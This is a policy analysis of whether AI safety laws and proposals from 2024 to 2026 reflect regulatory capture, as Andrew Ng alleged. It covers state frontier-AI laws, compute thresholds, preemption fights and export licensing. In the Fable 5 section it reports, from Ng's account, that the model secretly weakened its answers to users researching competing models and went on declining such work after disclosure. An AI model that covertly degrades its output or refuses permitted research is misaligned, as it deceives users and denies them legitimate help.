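The comparison with SB 1047 below uses the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and takes that law's penalty cap from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). For New York, it uses the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). For Illinois, it uses Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

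| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
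| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |
| Government approval before release | No | No | No, but large developers must file a statement | No, but large developers must register |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.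 The RAISE Act's duties are nearly identical, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

The exemption from the opening example is therefore now law in three states, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company does not qualify for the exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's original act defined large developers by computation, and that the amendment replaced this definition with the revenue test. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency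 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's law comes closest to licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and must be renewed every two years. This amounts to registration, because the section that requires it does not let the state refuse a developer for having an unsafe model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of any company the requirement covers. The state can add reporting requirements later, but turning registration into licensing would need a much larger change.

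Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation. Anthropic was among those whose concerns led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station My Rewind 93.5. Anthropic would have to pay for these audits, while a small competitor would not, so the amendments look more like an attempt to make its own burden tolerable than to impose one on others.

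The effect on open-weight developers is modest. In California and New York, publishing the weights of a frontier model counts as deploying it, so the developer has to publish the same report as a closed company would. Neither law requires the developer to recall or monitor copies. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns of it, so a developer that cannot monitor copies can still meet it. The cybersecurity duty applies only to "unreleased" weights. People who adapt a published model also seem to fall outside these rules, because both laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that uses a little computing power to adapt a giant open model would therefore not become a frontier developer.

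These laws are very different from those Ng feared. They show that legislators can respond to catastrophic risk without requiring licences or crushing open source, but they do not show that a licensing requirement would have been harmless.

### Whether computation is the right measure

All three laws use the kind of compute threshold that Ng had compared to regulating motors by horsepower. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter to identify models that might be dangerous, which are then tested to find out whether they are. Under this approach, regulators also update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Ng's comparison doesn't fully answer this argument, because a filter doesn't have to measure danger accurately as long as it rarely misses a dangerous model.

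By late 2026 the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations was missing a lot of models. In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold, because Kaplan said only "most".

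Most of the Claude models still fall below the 10²⁶ threshold even though SB 53 and the RAISE Act count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Neither law's definition mentions the computation a developer uses on other models that help to train the new one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, and synthetic data as examples of methods that improve models but are often not counted. When 10²⁶ became a popular threshold, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 percent of the total computation, and more computation reliably produced a more capable model.

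Ng was therefore right that computation is a poor guide to risk, and the evidence is stronger now than when he said it. But this flaw does not support his claim that such laws would protect large companies from smaller competitors. When a capable model falls below the computation threshold, the large company that trained it has no legal duty to publish a risk report for it. This makes the law too weak, but it does not add a burden on small developers.

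Fixing the threshold in SB 53 could revive Ng's concern. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and a lower threshold would cover more small and open developers. If legislators kept the revenue test, it would still exempt them from the main duties. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed it as one basis for voluntary limits on new models. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. It also doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

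### What policy experts feared

The threshold's failure fits what many policy experts had expected from industry influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The researchers sought a range of political views and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewees were mostly American and included a current and a former congressional staffer.

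Most of them worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One thought AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products for this to be a goal. The other said barriers to entry were irrelevant when training runs cost a billion dollars. The $2 million in the earlier example would add 0.2 percent to that cost.

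Experts described agenda-setting, meaning control over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, the selective release of information in nine, and status and the media in seven each. Ng's account of lobbyists using fear would be a case of agenda-setting, but in most of the experts' examples, companies argued against regulation. They told officials that it would mean losing the race with China, or that it would harm open source, "an engine of economic growth". Two experts independently mentioned Mistral, a French developer of open models, which had lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act through a co-founder who was a former government official.

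Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warned against declaring that capture had occurred while the debate was still going on, and noted that some companies' accusations of capture seemed to serve their own interests. However, the sample was small, and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. Because the group was chosen to exclude AI developers, it might also have been more likely than most to see the danger in weak rules.

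One interviewee described a subtler strategy than the one Ng alleged, and it fits the later laws better. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. The findings in SB 53 acknowledge that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Yet the bill's sponsors were advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The revenue test also exempts most of the competitors. The law therefore fits the strategy only in that it costs the largest companies little, because it requires little more than they were already doing.

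## How the argument was used from 2024 to 2026

### From a complaint to government policy

On 30 May 2024 Ng put his case to American competition officials at a conference held by the Justice Department and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. GovCIO Media's *Why AI Needs Open Source, Competition Amid Regulation* quotes him as saying that some companies were lobbying "under the guise of 'safety'" for rules to stifle open source, though he still named no company. Another speaker, Atur Desai of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also wanted to encourage open source, but he hoped small firms could "safely comply with the same protocols as large firms". If regulators can make that possible, the cost of compliance is a reason for careful rules rather than no rules.

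In February 2025 US Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that he also suggested companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Unlike Ng, he named the company he meant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied later that month that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, and that it had supported California's exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had already proposed a similar exemption in July, when it called for transparency rules that would apply only to companies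 with annual revenue of around $100 million or spending of around $1 billion, PPC Land reported. Its proposal to exempt most start-ups makes it unlikely that Anthropic was trying to burden them, though it might still have wanted to burden larger rivals.

In November Sacks offered a second explanation, blaming the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of nonprofits, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors. Philanthropists don't usually need protection from competitors, so this is not regulatory capture in the ordinary sense, although three of the donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, had also invested in Anthropic. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, a movement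 many of the donors belong to, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If he is right, spending on warnings of extinction cannot explain much of the distrust.

### Reverse regulatory capture and federal preemption

Critics of this argument call its misuse "reverse regulatory capture". They use the term for cases where firms that want to escape a rule, or those firms' allies, accuse the rule's supporters of seeking capture. If the tactic works, the firms end up under-regulated, which is itself a form of capture. The tactic is easy to use because accusations about motives are hard to disprove, and it appeals most to people who already distrust large companies. But the charge of reverse capture is also about motives, so it needs evidence too. One useful test is to ask who would benefit if the rule disappeared.

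The campaign for federal preemption, which would override state AI laws with US federal law or policy, is a good test of the argument. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to preempt state laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and in December President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Platformer reported that officials in his administration also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency.

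The state frontier laws put their main duties only on large companies, so overriding them without a replacement would help the largest developers and do almost nothing for start-ups. Concern for start-ups cannot explain that part of the campaign. But states also regulate many other uses of AI, sometimes without exempting small firms, and a start-up could sincerely want preemption because it may struggle to follow fifty sets of rules.

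The strength of the reverse capture charge depends largely on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. The charge fits the 2025 moratorium well, because the moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange. OpenAI's 2026 policy framework did offer some, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the safety rules would need. These gaps don't prove bad faith, since policymakers would have to create many of those institutions anyway, but they mean that OpenAI could have got relief from state laws well before the federal system worked.

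Later bills in Congress fit Ng's charge less well. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) said the House draft barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models and placed its own duties mainly on developers with revenue above $500 million. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

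By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go much further, with a draft that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three state frontier laws lets officials block a model because it is unsafe, so a company that supported preemption to avoid regulation could have ended up more heavily regulated.

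Preemption was still in dispute at the end of November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Meanwhile, states kept legislating. CSIS, a Washington think tank, studied laws and bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. Industry influence could explain that pattern, but ordinary compromise between legislators would also produce it.

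### Ng's letters and the White House order

In March 2026 the White House proposed a national legislative framework that would preempt state limits on AI development but leave states in charge of zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI. Ng endorsed the framework in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), a letter in The Batch. He feared that one badly drafted state law could stifle development in every state, because developers cannot easily build a separate model for each one. But the state laws on frontier AI then in force or forthcoming put little burden on start-ups, so his position makes more sense as a precaution against a future law that does not exempt them.

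In the same letter, Ng wrote that the extinction message had "largely failed". He cited a large study by a British group that tested messages designed to alarm people about AI. Warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. If legislators respond to what worries voters, this finding weakens premise 4, that fear of extinction moves legislators towards licensing. Ng still repeated that big AI companies were calling AI dangerous in order to block open-source competitors. He compared the AI companies to oil companies, which he said had spread fear of nuclear power.

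He soon had to concede more. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and the Trump administration began to discuss reviewing new models before release, although Trump had revoked Biden's testing requirements on his first day back in office. Platformer reported that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order centred on a voluntary 30-day review, according to Digital Applied (2026).

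In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), Ng called the order "a close call" but a reasonable compromise, and thanked Sacks for helping to keep it moderate. He called it "a legitimate risk" that attackers might exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them. This was consistent with his 2023 position that governments should have evidence of danger before acting, since Mythos had provided some. He also warned that a legitimate risk would give lobbyists "an even more powerful weapon" than science fiction had. This is the weak version of his original charge, that lobbyists exploit a sincere fear, without the premise that the fear is unfounded.

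Ng illustrated the danger of over-regulation with hair braiding. Many American states require hundreds of hours of training for a braiding licence, and he thought no regulation would be better than that. The example resembles the occupational licensing that Stigler studied, and it shows how a real but tiny risk can be used to justify a harmful rule. But the worst outcome Ng mentioned was lice or an infection, and his preference for no regulation over too much is much harder to defend where a mistake could disable a hospital or a power grid.

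### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Ng wrote that the limits on hacking and bioweapons were well justified, but that Anthropic had also restricted the use of Fable 5 to develop competing language models. By his account, Anthropic at first secretly weakened the model's answers when it detected such research. After a backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it did this, but Fable 5 still would not use its newest capabilities to help AI researchers.

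The Commerce Department then required an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for all users. The government lifted the controls after about two weeks, first on Mythos on Friday 26 June and then on Fable the following Tuesday, according to *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026).

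Ng accused Anthropic of using safety arguments "to hinder potential competitors", and the first part of the episode gives him some support. Anthropic had cited safety as a reason to make its rivals' research harder, and had initially hidden what it was doing. But it did this through its own product, not by lobbying for a law, so it was not regulatory capture. Its motive is also unclear, because it was publicly warning that automated AI research could speed up other dangers. If it believed this, it had a reason to restrict such research even without competitors.

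The licence fits Ng's theory badly. It was the kind of government permission he had warned about, but an agency imposed it on the company that Sacks had accused of seeking regulatory capture. The agency used its existing power over exports rather than a new law, and the stated reason was national security rather than extinction. The licence also helped open models. Kahn reported that businesses had begun looking for alternatives that nobody could switch off, and that the most capable open models came from China.

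Ng tried to explain this by saying that "fear-based marketing" makes a government more likely to treat a product as a weapon. He quoted Altman, who had mocked Anthropic for claiming to have built a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter. A company could stoke fear for profit and lose control of the result. But if a licence counts as evidence of a company's scheme whether it protects the company or shuts down its product, we can learn little from the outcome about whether there was a scheme. Ng opposed the export controls, as he had opposed licensing, and did not welcome Anthropic's misfortune.

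The government denied that it was licensing models, but Kahn thought it essentially was, under rules that officials seemed to be making up as they went along. Such a system favours companies with good political connections. Ng's account of capture was about lobbyists and legislation, and largely left out this risk. Published standards would reduce the risk, and the government was reportedly working on some with the leading laboratories.

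### Mandatory testing and open-weight models

Earlier in June, Amodei had asked for rules much closer to licensing than any of the state laws. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that transparency laws had been the right approach while the risks were uncertain, but that Mythos had shown the need for binding rules. He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

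Here the head of a leading AI company was warning of danger and asking for a government power to keep models off the market, which is what Ng had accused large companies of doing. The details fit his theory less well. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no duties under the framework, even if it trained such a model. Anthropic also opposes preemption unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strict as the measures in the framework.

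However, the exemption would not cover open-weight models from large companies. Under one option in the framework, an agency could act when a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. An open model, whose safeguards users can remove, might fail a test that an equally capable closed model would pass. Amodei's plan could therefore reduce the supply of free models without regulating any small firms. That would serve Anthropic's interests, but it might also serve the public's, because the open model may be more dangerous.

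The US government was already considering restrictions on powerful open models from China. According to Axios (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 22 July over "industrial-scale distillation attacks", in which Chinese firms allegedly trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The White House's top science official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology in this way. Sanctions for copying would be narrower than a ban on open weights, but they could still cut American start-ups off from some of the best free models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

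The open letter that Huang championed followed on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it and counts 235 companies among its signatories. They argued that attackers can breach closed models too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique. Microsoft had asked for licences in 2023, so its support for the letter counts against the idea that large closed-model companies always have an interest in restricting open ones. But Microsoft had a commercial reason to sign, because it rents out computing power, which customers need to run open models.

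Willison reported that Anthropic, which had declined to sign, replied three days later. It said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic's framework is consistent with that denial because it contains no ban, though its tests could stop some open releases. The crackdown would also protect Anthropic's investment in its models.

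In August, the investor Gavin Baker claimed on Sacks's podcast to have heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied on X on 15 August that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tried to design proposals that would slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he pointed to the exemptions in those proposals. He also wanted rules to leave room for open weights.

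Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead. This is a serious objection to mandatory testing, but it is hard to reconcile with his charge of regulatory capture. If only the largest developers needed approval, the delays would give smaller competitors time to catch up. Kahn defended Amodei with a comparison to restaurants, noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them even though large chains find food-safety rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

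### Ng's charge in late 2026

Ng repeated his accusation in an interview with Marina Mogilko on her podcast, Silicon Valley Girl, published on 28 August as *The Fear About AI and Your Job Is Bigger Than the Actual Risk*. According to transcript excerpts in NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客:AI 恐慌是被制造出来的* (2026), he traced much of the misinformation about AI to an attempt at "PR and regulatory capture" that had begun two or three years earlier. He said a handful of leading companies had spent billions on models and found it inconvenient when others gave theirs away. He offered no new evidence of those companies' intentions. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) described his statements as assertions about motives rather than demonstrated facts.

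When Mogilko raised Bengio's fear that people could not control an AI smarter than themselves, Ng compared AI to aircraft. He said nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, but engineers learned from early crashes and made flying safe. Amodei had used the same comparison to argue for mandatory testing, and regulators as well as engineers helped make flying safe. The analogy also holds only if people survive the early accidents and learn from them, which those who fear extinction doubt.

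In September Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom, for publicity and to shape regulation, and was doing so again. In March he had written that his side had beaten back the extinction message, which had evidently returned by September. But the new wave of warnings began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and he was accusing the company rather than promoting it. His post was viewed 150 million times. Constantin found that people who posted similar warnings afterwards were imitating him and had not coordinated.

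By 2026, people who wanted more regulation were also worried about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah shared Ng's distrust of the companies but drew a different conclusion from it.
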